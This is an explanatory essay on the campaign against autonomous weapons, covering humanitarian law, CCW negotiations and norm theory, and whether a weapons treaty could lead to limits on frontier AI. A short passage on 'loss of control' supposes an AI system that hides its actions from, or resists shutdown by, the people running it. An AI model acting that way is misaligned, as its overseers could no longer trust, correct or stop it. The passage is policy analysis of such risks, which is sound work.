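# The Campaign Against Autonomous Weapons and Limits on Frontier AI

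## What are autonomous weapons, and what would limits on frontier AI be?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2013, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed governments for a treaty on such weapons, arguing mainly from the laws of war and the protection of civilians. More recently, researchers, companies and governments have argued over limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

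The campaign against autonomous weapons may have made limits on frontier AI more likely, kept international concern about AI focused on weapons, or made little difference. No known study measures its effect directly. Any answer requires being clear about what each side wants to restrict, and the two targets overlap less than the shared term "AI" suggests.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that describes itself as the guardian of the laws of war, defines them this way, as do many states. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person switches it on, sensors and software pick the target and trigger the force.

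The remote pilot of an armed drone watches the camera feed, picks out a vehicle and fires. The drone may have plenty of automation, such as for steering or keeping a lock on a vehicle the pilot has already chosen, but it is not an autonomous weapon because a person has decided what it will hit and when.

An operator might send a drone to circle over a stretch of road for two hours and attack tanks. Its sensors measure things like heat, shape and speed, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of how a tank appears to those sensors. When the readings match, the drone attacks. The operator wanted to destroy tanks but did not choose which tank to hit or when, and may not know afterwards why the drone struck where it did. ICRC adviser Neil Davison says in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers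 the strike, not the user."

Software that sifts surveillance data and gives an officer a list of suggested targets also falls outside the definition. The ICRC treats such "decision support systems" as a separate subject because a person still decides on the strike. The distinction can become unclear, since an officer who approves suggestions too fast to check them is hardly selecting targets, even though a human has formally made the choice. Decision support also seems to be the military work that a general-purpose AI model, which is good at reading and summarising, could take on most easily.

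A weapon can meet this definition without AI. A landmine does, because its sensor is a pressure plate, its target profile is a certain weight, and whoever steps on it sets it off. So do the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, at least in their automatic modes. According to the ICRC, militaries mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. Mines are the main exception. Armies used them with far less restraint, and the harm to civilians led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

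Most AI is not a weapon. Translation programs and chatbots, for example, do not select targets or apply force. AI and autonomous weapons overlap only in weapons whose targeting software relies on AI. There, AI makes the existing problem worse, because machine-learning software builds its own model of a task from data, and people often cannot explain why it produced a given result. The ICRC argues that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if the user cannot understand or predict what it will do. It considers weapons whose software keeps changing after launch likely to be unlawful in any circumstances.

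People have not always defined autonomous weapons as broadly as the ICRC does. At the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) described fully autonomous weapons as "potential future weapons", but under the ICRC's definition autonomous weapons have existed for as long as mines have. People who disagree about whether killer robots already exist may therefore disagree only about the definition.

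### The laws of war and the convention on weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), the formal name for the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, regardless of who started it. It applies to any weapon, old or new. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. This rule is hard to build into a target profile because a person's status can change in seconds. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender and another who is about to shoulder one and fire, whose movements could look alike to a sensor. Objects pose a milder version of the problem. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a lawful target only while it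 carries them, and a truck of the same shape may be full of fleeing families. An enemy submarine, by contrast, is always a military objective, and its sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank in an empty field and the same tank beside a crowded market therefore call for different judgements, though they match the profile equally well.

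The rule of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is or calling off an attack when the facts change. An operator who cannot know when a weapon will strike has fewer chances to do either.

The ICRC argues from these rules that the law places the judgement on human commanders, who cannot hand it to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon can exercise that judgement only before activation, so they must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC considers this realistic only under tight limits on targets, place and duration. For weapons that target people directly, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations.

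The disputed question is whether a new treaty is needed. In 2013, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban and held that existing law would suffice. Governments were still divided on this question in November 2026, according to the news outlet Anews. The ICRC agrees that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons, but argues that a treaty should specify which ones for states and weapon developers before looser practice becomes normal.

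States have mostly held this argument within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons causing unnecessary suffering or striking civilians indiscriminately. It has a general framework and, so far, five protocols, each covering one type of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons or mines. Any party may propose a further protocol, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. Campaigners most often cite the precedent of Protocol IV of 1995, which banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them.

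UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention as of March 2025. They decide by consensus, so in practice one government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention. The parties also hold a Review Conference every five years. The latest, in November 2026, gave the experts two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

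### Who founded the campaign, and what it wants

On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The organisations were Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. By the campaign's public launch in London in April 2013, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had also joined the steering committee (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launch statement, 2013).

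The coalition's members were largely disarmament, peace and human rights groups, and several had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, founded in 2009, came closest to being a body of technical experts. It included roboticists as well as philosophers and lawyers, but it focused on military robots. The coalition was not set up to deal with AI in general.

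By late 2013 the campaign had 48 member organisations in 23 countries. It now has more than 300 in over 75, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021. The steering committee now includes Amnesty International and Privacy International, which brings in people who work on surveillance and civilian technology. The ICRC has no seat on the committee, though the campaign's current director, Nicole van Rooijen, worked at the ICRC for more than a decade.

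In 2013 Stop Killer Robots wanted a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The campaign now covers a much broader class of weapons, defined roughly as the ICRC defines it, and wants a treaty that would prohibit some of them and regulate the design and use of the rest. One prohibition would cover weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", for example because the user cannot limit where or for how long they operate. By this phrase the campaign means that the people who use a weapon should understand how it works and where they are using it well enough to predict its effects and make a real moral and legal judgement. The other prohibition would cover all autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control, because the campaign regards using sensors to sort people in order to kill them as dehumanising in itself.

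The change makes sense because the definition covers everything that fires by sensor. A total ban would include the guns that protect ships from missiles, and few navies would give those up. The ICRC wants much the same two-part treaty and states in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. Just before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign called for time-limited negotiations on a new CCW protocol.

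The campaign asks for a treaty that covers only weapons, but its stated goals are broader. It also opposes automated killing in policing and border control, and it speaks of human control over technologies that affect people's lives. A reader could take these goals as an opening towards AI policy generally.

### What frontier AI is, and the limits people propose

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary two years later. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and other data, at a cost that only a few companies can afford.

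Developers train a model broadly and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than choosing its abilities one by one. This is a large part of why people want limits. A model might turn out to be able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen or break into computer networks. Some researchers also fear that sufficiently capable systems will act against the intentions of the people who run them.

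Mandatory testing is the least restrictive of the proposals. Before a model's release, the developer or a government body would have to test it for particular dangerous abilities and report the results to a regulator or the public. Testing alone would not stop a model from being developed or released.

Licensing would go further by requiring a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model above a certain level, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine. Critics object that the largest companies could afford a licence while smaller rivals could not, and that a regulator would need expertise that mostly exists inside the companies.

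A capability threshold is an ability, defined in advance, that triggers new requirements once tests show that a model has it. These might be tighter security around the model, access for approved users only, or a halt to further development. Several companies have set their own thresholds, and a law would take away their freedom to revise them. Because abilities are hard to measure before a model exists, some proposals instead use the amount of computing power used in training, which officials can calculate beforehand but which is only loosely related to danger.

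A pause would stop the training of models beyond some level, for a fixed period or until certain conditions hold. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A pause requires the most trust, since each company and country has to believe that the others have stopped.

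The campaign's aims differ greatly from those of limits on frontier AI. Its treaty would prohibit a cheap drone that uses a small image-recognition program to hunt for human figures, but limits on frontier AI would not cover the drone because its program is nowhere near the frontier. Those limits have been proposed largely for cases such as a company training a general model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The campaign's treaty would not apply there because the model does not select a target and fire.

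An army could build a frontier model into a drone's targeting system, in which case both sets of rules would matter. The treaty would bind the state in how it designs and uses the drone, but the company could go on training the model and selling it to everyone else. The campaign's original demand covered development and production as well as use. But a firm that develops an autonomous weapon knows it is making a weapon, and a state that bans the project loses only the weapon. Banning the training of a general model would also prevent useful applications such as translation and programming help, and the developer may not know how dangerous the model is until training is done.

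## How did the campaign tie AI to the laws of war?

Around 2010, few governments had a position on weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners against them got governments to listen by linking the issue to a principle states had long accepted, that armies must spare civilians. Activists had done much the same with landmines in the 1990s, and political scientists had studied their methods.

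### How a new rule borrows from an old one

Political scientists call a standard of behaviour that states expect of one another a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. First, people or organisations called "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade states to adopt a new standard, since they can rarely force a powerful government to do anything. If enough states adopt it, a "norm cascade" follows, in which others quickly do the same, even without pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate and be well regarded. In the third stage, people stop arguing about the norm, as almost everyone has about whether women should vote.

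Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have accepted the norm. Which states accept it also matters, since a ban on a weapon achieves little if the countries that make it don't join. By May 1997 some 60 states backed a ban on anti-personnel mines. France and Britain, both producers, decided to support it in the middle of that year, and in December more than 120 states signed the treaty, though the United States did not. Finnemore and Sikkink called their hypotheses tentative and had no theory of why the tipping point falls where it does. They also based their account partly on the landmine ban, so the ban's success is not an independent test.

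Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) is about "transnational advocacy networks", groups that, according to a Carnegie Endowment report on the book, share values and a vocabulary and constantly exchange information. Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns do especially well when they concern bodily harm to innocent or vulnerable people and when only a short chain of events connects the cause to the harm. Finnemore and Sikkink used this to explain why the campaign for women's suffrage succeeded while the campaign against alcohol, which many of the same people ran, did not. Landmines fit both conditions closely, since anyone can see the connection when a child steps on a mine and loses a leg.

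In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the landmine campaign, Richard Price called the campaign's central technique grafting. Campaigners win acceptance for a new norm by presenting it as an extension of one that people already hold. Mines cannot distinguish soldiers from children, so campaigners could argue that a ban followed from the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. The political scientist Charli Carpenter also credits the landmine campaign's appeal to its links with existing taboos, according to E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War*. The same essay points out that defenders of mines could not argue that "people kill people", because a mine goes off without anyone deciding to set it off. By today's definition a mine is an autonomous weapon, which made the landmine campaign an obvious model.

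Campaigners have to build the link between a new weapon and an existing prohibition, and they choose which resemblance to stress. In his research on chemical weapons, Price argued that gas was no more terrible than other weapons and traced part of its stigma to an association with poison, which states had already outlawed. The campaign compared autonomous weapons with landmines, which made them a problem of protecting civilians. A comparison with nuclear missiles on high alert would have made them a problem of stability between great powers, and one with unreliable software would have made them an engineering problem.

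### The roboticists' warning and the campaigners' delay

The early warnings came from outside the disarmament organisations. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and the next year they held a conference in Berlin on limiting armed robots. They worried about the laws of war, especially whether a robot could tell soldiers from civilians, and about international security. Also in 2010, Philip Alston, the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, urged governments to consider the legal, ethical and moral implications of robotic weapons. He did not list security, which had only a small part in the campaign that followed.

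For about three years the large humanitarian organisations left the issue alone. Part of the reason was probably that the weapons did not exist yet, there were no victims to photograph, and the subject sounded like science fiction.

Carpenter thinks that connections mattered too. For *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she used surveys, focus groups and an analysis of advocacy groups' websites to find out how activists choose which problems to work on. She concluded that well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, judging a proposed cause partly by the people and organisations attached to it and by how it relates to causes they already support. Killer robots were one of her three case studies, along with campaigns against infant male circumcision and for compensating civilians harmed in war. On this account, the robotics committee had the expertise but needed well-connected allies to vouch for the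 issue. By late 2012 it had them. Human Rights Watch had helped to lead the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, another of the coalition's founding organisations.

Carpenter's explanation fits the timing, though other things had changed too. American drone strikes were constantly in the news, and campaigners had recently finished negotiating the ban on cluster munitions, which left them time for a new campaign. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and concluded that success depends on uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. Governments were uncertain about autonomous weapons in 2012,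 and Human Rights Watch and its allies could provide the other three conditions.

Human Rights Watch set out this new framing in *Losing Humanity*, published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012. The report cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away and asked governments to ban them before then. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

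The story gave the campaign an innocent victim and a direct link between the weapon and the harm, both of which landmine campaigners had found in hospitals. But this victim was imaginary, and governments that wanted the weapons could point that out.

The name "killer robots" also mattered. Finnemore and Sikkink write that norm entrepreneurs can create an issue by finding the right words for it, and note that opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision". "Killer robots" identifies both a culprit and a crime. It also narrows the subject, because people who hear it picture a machine shooting someone and are unlikely to think of a warning system that wrongly reports a missile attack.

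### Why the campaign looked to blinding lasers

The first international discussion took place in May 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, presented a report calling for national moratoria on "lethal autonomous robotics". Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, so the council could have discussed armed police robots as readily as military ones. France then proposed moving the subject to the CCW, and that November the convention's parties agreed to hold informal meetings in 2014.

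The CCW suited the coalition because it deals with the humanitarian effects of weapons, the major military powers belong to it, and campaigners could argue their case at its informal meetings. But the choice of forum limited what they could ask for. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that the organisation through which people promote a norm tends to shape the norm, as the World Bank's economists shaped ideas about development. The CCW could produce a rule about weapons in armed conflict, but AI research and machines that make decisions about civilians in peacetime were outside its remit.

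The convention had also once banned a weapon in advance. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland, working with the ICRC, began to press for a ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. Many governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. In 1994 the ICRC issued a pamphlet whose title linked lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Campaigners also argued that permanent blindness was the kind of unnecessary suffering that the laws of war already prohibited. Then, in early 1995, sellers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, and the danger no longer seemed remote. After lobbying by Human Rights Watch among others, the United States cancelled its research programme and came to support a ban on intentional blinding. The convention's parties adopted the ban as Protocol IV later that year.

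In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn argues that Protocol IV is the right model for autonomous weapons. States identified an unacceptable effect, banned it before armies got used to it, and left useful lasers such as range-finders alone. She would likewise ban systems that attack people without meaningful human control and regulate the rest. She contrasts lasers with landmines, which armies already had in large numbers. Because the CCW requires consensus, its members could agree only to tighter restrictions on mines in 1996, so supporters of a ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside it. Even that treaty has proved fragile, as several European states announced or pursued plans to withdraw in 2025.

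The comparison with lasers has a serious weakness. Blinding lasers had little military use, so governments gave up little by renouncing them. Autonomous weapons can react faster than a person, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and spare an army's own soldiers. A state that renounces them while its rivals build them gives up much more.

### What the arguments rest on

The campaign has relied mainly on four arguments, and they depend on AI to very different degrees.

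The campaign originally argued that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. That was true of the machines of 2012, but it may not stay true as technology improves. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replied that a robot only has to do better than human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger. Even Sparrow, one of the robotics committee's founders, accepts that some uses, such as hunting submarines, would pose little danger to civilians.

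The argument also complicates the case for a treaty. If no autonomous weapon can comply with the law, existing law already forbids all of them, and states should reach that conclusion when they review new weapons. Campaigners can answer that a treaty would still be useful because governments reach different verdicts on the same weapon and rarely publish them. But the case for a treaty then depends on distrust of how states apply the law as well as on the defects of machines.

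Better technology would do less to weaken the argument from accountability. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians and nobody intended it. Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed in such a case, because the programmer could not foresee the decision, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Human Rights Watch developed the legal side in *Mind the Gap* (2015), arguing that criminal law would seldom reach a commander who neither ordered nor expected the attack, and that victims would struggle to sue a manufacturer. Defenders of the weapons reply that a commander who launches something they do not understand is reckless, and that the state is responsible for what its forces do. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that someone could be held responsible, and the campaign worries that in practice nobody would be.

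Campaigners relied on the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under its modern form, even where no treaty applies, people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that a machine without compassion is contrary to the principles of humanity, and it cites opinion polls and statements by experts, religious leaders and governments as evidence of the public conscience.

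The clause's legal force is uncertain. Some lawyers think it can by itself make a weapon unlawful, while others read it as a reminder that customary law still applies. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but in the same opinion it declined to find that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. The clause probably helps campaigners more as a reason to write a new rule than as a rule a court would enforce.

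The argument from human dignity goes further than the others because it would hold even if the machines made no mistakes. Heyns asked in his 2013 report whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. On this view, people are owed at least the possibility that another person will consider sparing them. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that it makes a moral difference whether a human or a machine decides, and his objection has some force. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and critics of mines and booby traps have rarely objected that these devices violate soldiers' dignity. It is also unclear why the argument should apply only to weapons that target people, when an autonomous attack on a tank kills its crew.

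The argument that autonomous weapons endanger civilians gets weaker as AI gets better, because anyone who opposed these weapons only because they misidentify people would have to welcome a sufficiently accurate one. People who want limits on frontier AI, by contrast, worry more as the systems become more capable. The arguments from accountability and dignity do not depend on how powerful an AI system is, so they would apply to a crude automatic gun as much as to an advanced one.

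### Did the landmine strategy suit this weapon?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, raised a related criticism from within the movement (Sauer belongs to the robotics committee). Their *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) argued that the campaign had modelled itself on the bans on landmines and blinding lasers, although autonomous weapons resemble those weapons only superficially. Inspectors can count mines and armies can destroy them, but autonomy is a function that the same drone may have or lack depending on its software. Retired American generals had also said publicly that they could do without mines, whereas many armies expect a great deal from autonomy.

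Rosert and Sauer recommended relying less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, since better machines could make it false, and more on human dignity. They also thought campaigners should ask for a general duty to keep weapons under human control, so that states would not have to agree on exactly which weapons to ban. The coalition's present demands are close to this advice, as they emphasize meaningful human control and the wrong of sorting people in order to kill them. But the coalition had already been talking about human control for years when Rosert and Sauer made their recommendations, so the change may owe little to them.

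Even this version of the campaign might not persuade the governments that matter most. Appeals to human dignity are unlikely to make the United States and Russia give up what they regard as a military advantage. They might be more receptive to the argument that software spreads easily, that their lead will not last, and that other countries' machines will then threaten them. The superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons during the Cold War for similar reasons. But an agreement on autonomous weapons would need inspections, and nobody has a reliable way to check what software a drone is running.

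The political scientist Margarita Petrova studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed. She argues that norms can take off because of great-power opposition as well as in spite of it. Such opposition may help campaigners get a treaty signed, but it would help less with enforcing one, because the countries outside the treaty would be building most of the weapons.

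### What the framing left out

The laws of war do not limit how many weapons states build or how quickly they deploy them, so a government that orders thousands of autonomous drones to match a rival breaks no rule about civilians. Altmann and Sauer wrote about this gap in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They feared that opposing systems would react to each other faster than people could intervene and turn a border incident into a war that neither government wanted. They complained that researchers had paid this danger comparatively little attention.

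This kind of instability can arise without autonomous weapons. For example, an officer with a minute to accept or reject a computer's account of an incoming attack could start a war while fully controlling the weapons. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* that robots would make it easier to go to war, and the coalition has often spoken of an arms race. But these security concerns remained supporting points, and the CCW was set up to discuss humanitarian harm.

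Loss of control, meaning an AI system that works against the people running it, was also missing. Such a system might hide what it is doing or resist being shut down, and it could do so in a company's data centre with no weapon involved. Rules about where and for how long a commander lets a drone operate would do little about that.

The campaign also left out AI outside war. This was sensible in 2013, because asking for rules on hiring software and credit scores too would have made it hard to get any treaty.

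### Digital dehumanisation

Stop Killer Robots has since tried to bring some civilian uses of AI back into its campaign. It now describes autonomous weapons as the extreme case of "digital dehumanisation", by which it means reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. Its examples include police robots and automated decisions in everyday life. The coalition argues that if people accept machines that kill, they will find it harder to resist machine decisions elsewhere. Automated Decision Research, its monitoring project, has written about problems that civilian and military systems share, such as biased data and people's tendency to defer to computers.

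This applies the dignity argument outside war. When a border system flags someone as suspicious because of their face, or a drone attacks someone because of their shape, the person is harmed because a machine matched them to a pattern. The idea aligns the coalition with groups that campaign on surveillance, policing and discrimination, and gives those groups a reason to care about a weapons treaty.

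The idea of digital dehumanisation does much less to support limits on frontier AI. It concerns what a system does to a person, and the system can be very simple. A welfare office that cuts off benefits using a crude scoring formula would be a clear case. A company that trains a dangerous model has not sorted or judged anybody, so the idea gives no reason to test that model or stop its training. The idea does apply when somebody uses a frontier model to make decisions about people, but even then the objection is to that use.

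## Why might a weapons treaty help or hinder limits on frontier AI?

The campaign's arguments do little to support limits on frontier AI, but a weapons treaty could affect those limits indirectly. Governments that have agreed on one rule about AI may find it easier to agree on the next, or they may feel they have dealt with the subject.

On the pathway view, work on autonomous weapons makes limits on frontier AI more likely. On the confinement view, that work kept concern about AI focused on weapons. On the no-effect view, the two efforts developed separately.

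### Aguirre's dry run

The fullest case for the pathway view comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 call for a pause. He wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020) for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but he had the impression that they thought killer robots were a minor issue. He called governing autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI.

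He also gave two reasons for a treaty that are unrelated to AGI. Small drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, which he estimated would cost about $400 per death. Autonomous weapons could also make wars more likely, including nuclear ones. If he is right about either, a treaty is worth having even if the dry run doesn't lead to limits on AGI.

The case for treating a weapons treaty as a dry run for limits on frontier AI rests on similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. With both, countries may neglect safety because they fear coming second. Governments and armies are likely to get involved and keep their work secret, and it is hard to say who is responsible for what the machine does. Early systems are dangerous because they work poorly, but the danger later comes from how capable they become. The campaign's original argument, that machines cannot tell soldiers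 from civilians, applies only to the early systems.

Aguirre thinks a treaty on autonomous weapons would also help with AGI in several ways, including by setting a precedent. Rival powers would have agreed on a line between decisions that people may hand over to AI and decisions that they may not. They would also have given up a race because each was better off if all of them did, and a government that later proposed limits on AGI could cite that example.

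A weapons treaty might also help by giving people practice at negotiating limits on AI. Aguirre doubts that the institutions and methods for governing AGI will appear quickly or from nowhere. Bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, write principles for AI, but he says they deliberately leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. Their officials therefore get no experience with governments that fear each other's armies. Weapons talks would provide it. Aguirre speaks generally of building "experience, capability, and best practices". Most of that would be held by individuals, such as diplomats who understand machine learning and engineers who know how to advise them.

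He also expects cooperation to become a habit, with each agreement creating mechanisms that make the next one easier. He hopes that people will learn caution from weapons, where it is obviously dangerous to assume that an AI system will do what its makers want, and apply that caution to other powerful systems.

He thought weapons were the easiest place to start. When AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for AI that the institute helped to draw up, the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons won the most support. The public also disliked these weapons, and few companies were making money from them yet.

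Setting a precedent requires a treaty, probably one that includes the main military powers, but diplomats could gain experience even from talks that fail. Aguirre's dry-run argument was about agreements between states, and when a reader raised rules for AI developers, he called that a "relatively distinct" question. His argument therefore supports a future treaty on AGI more directly than a national law on testing or licensing.

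### Replies from the sceptics

Readers of the post disagreed with Aguirre about nearly every step of his argument. One saw a more than 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from efforts to do science and engineering or build profitable services, and doubted that a treaty about warfare was the right tool for that case. Aguirre agreed that the weapons work would then matter less and the OECD's work more, but said it made sense to prepare for several scenarios because nobody knew which one they were in. Companies have built the frontier models so far, which is closer to the scenario the reader described.

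The same reader thought campaigners should have a workable proposal before they start. He considered a "human in the loop" requirement almost worthless, because an army could put someone in an office to press "confirm" every time. He compared it to a law against fake news in social media feeds, which sounds simple but would be hard to write because fake news is hard to define. Aguirre agreed that such a law would fail, but said that looking for something better could lead to good ideas, as it had when the institute brought weapons experts together. His post did outline a proposal in which states would first ban cheap anti-personnel weapons, which are easy to abuse and offer major powers little military advantage. States would leave most missile defences alone, and could agree rules on human control and on tracking the remaining weapons.

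The reader also worried that the treaty would use up countries' and companies' goodwill toward regulating AI globally. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill for international agreements was limited, and expected each agreement to help with the next. He admitted that it might work like national politics, where a party has limited political capital, and said that if he had to choose, he would take a treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons. The reader then explained that he mostly meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If AI companies had to follow a costly and pointless rule about military software, they would fight the next rule, even a good one.

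A different commenter objected to the whole approach. He believed that most regulation does harm, and that treaties share its faults because they have to be simple enough for parties who distrust each other. He also thought the dry run was risky, because by supporting a bad rule on weapons the institute would lose the trust it would need from governments and companies when it later asked for rules on AGI.

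Aguirre answered that governments will have some policy on autonomous weapons either way, so a treaty should be compared with the policies that armies would adopt without one. He thought the best models were the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty, which had made the world safer and left the biotechnology and space industries healthy. The commenter replied that the space treaty had left it unclear whether anyone could own an asteroid. Someone defending the treaty blamed governments for failing to update the 1967 text. The commenter thought this failure was predictable, since passing a law is much easier than getting rid of one.

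The biotechnology example is awkward for the pathway view. The weapons treaty barely affects the civilian industry, which is a good argument for such treaties, but people who want limits on frontier AI want them to affect the industry.

Kyle Bogosian had earlier argued, in an essay prompted by a 2017 open letter, that effective altruists should not campaign against these weapons at all. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting a research proposal for the US Army. He wrote that philosophers who object to killing by machine imagine a soldier who thinks about whether each killing is right. In his experience, an observer asks for artillery fire, a separate team checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Everyone follows a procedure, and nobody considers whether the strike as a whole is right. If innocent people die, the blame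 often falls on the commander whose procedures were bad, and it could likewise fall on whoever programmed a machine. If he is right, the campaign's argument from dignity fails even for weapons and leaves no principle about machine decisions to extend to other AI.

Bogosian also doubted that a ban would slow AGI. He argued that AGI would have so many uses that restricting one or two would hardly matter, that no army was at the forefront of AI research, and that arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security. He thought armies could even help with safety, since they would have to test their systems with oversight from ethics panels and international watchdogs. When a commenter repeated the point about safety under Aguirre's post, Aguirre replied that nobody was seriously proposing to ban every autonomous weapon, so armies could practise on defensive and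 non-lethal ones.

### Failure, weak treaties and narrow attention

Failure to agree on a treaty might also set a precedent. Autonomous weapons that target people are a fairly narrow class, and most governments say they dislike them. If governments cannot agree on those weapons after more than a decade of talks, they might conclude that no agreement is possible on general-purpose AI, which is harder to define and far more useful. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, published in Transformer, warned against a "ban or bust" attitude and pointed out that states that abandoned the talks would have to find a new approach from scratch.

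But failure in one forum has sometimes led to success in another, as it did with landmines. If the CCW fails on autonomous weapons, states might blame its consensus rule and still think AI can be governed.

A weak treaty might be worse for frontier AI than no treaty. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, one of Aguirre's models, as a warning, because major powers blocked a system for verifying it in 2001. Wan and colleagues fear that states will likewise sign a treaty on military AI that relies on voluntary self-reporting, with nobody checking the reports. A pause in frontier AI would depend on such checks, and a weapons treaty without inspections would give diplomats no practice with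 them.

On the confinement view, the campaign could hinder limits on frontier AI even if it succeeded. If the campaign's name and its choice of the CCW made AI look like a weapons problem, foreign ministries could believe that they already had an AI policy.

A report from Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, offers some evidence for part of this. *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* argued that the largest organisations concentrated on humanitarian harm and so neglected strategic dangers such as accidental escalation and nuclear instability. It recommended that donors fund research on those dangers and "confidence-building measures" (modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other) among the states most likely to use the weapons. It considered a ban less achievable. But this criticism is about which military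 dangers get attention, and it does not establish that governments would have thought harder about general-purpose models if nobody had campaigned against killer robots.

The 2024 position paper *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* argued that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with the risks of superintelligent AI. If the two causes compete for attention, the weapons campaign may sometimes have lost out.

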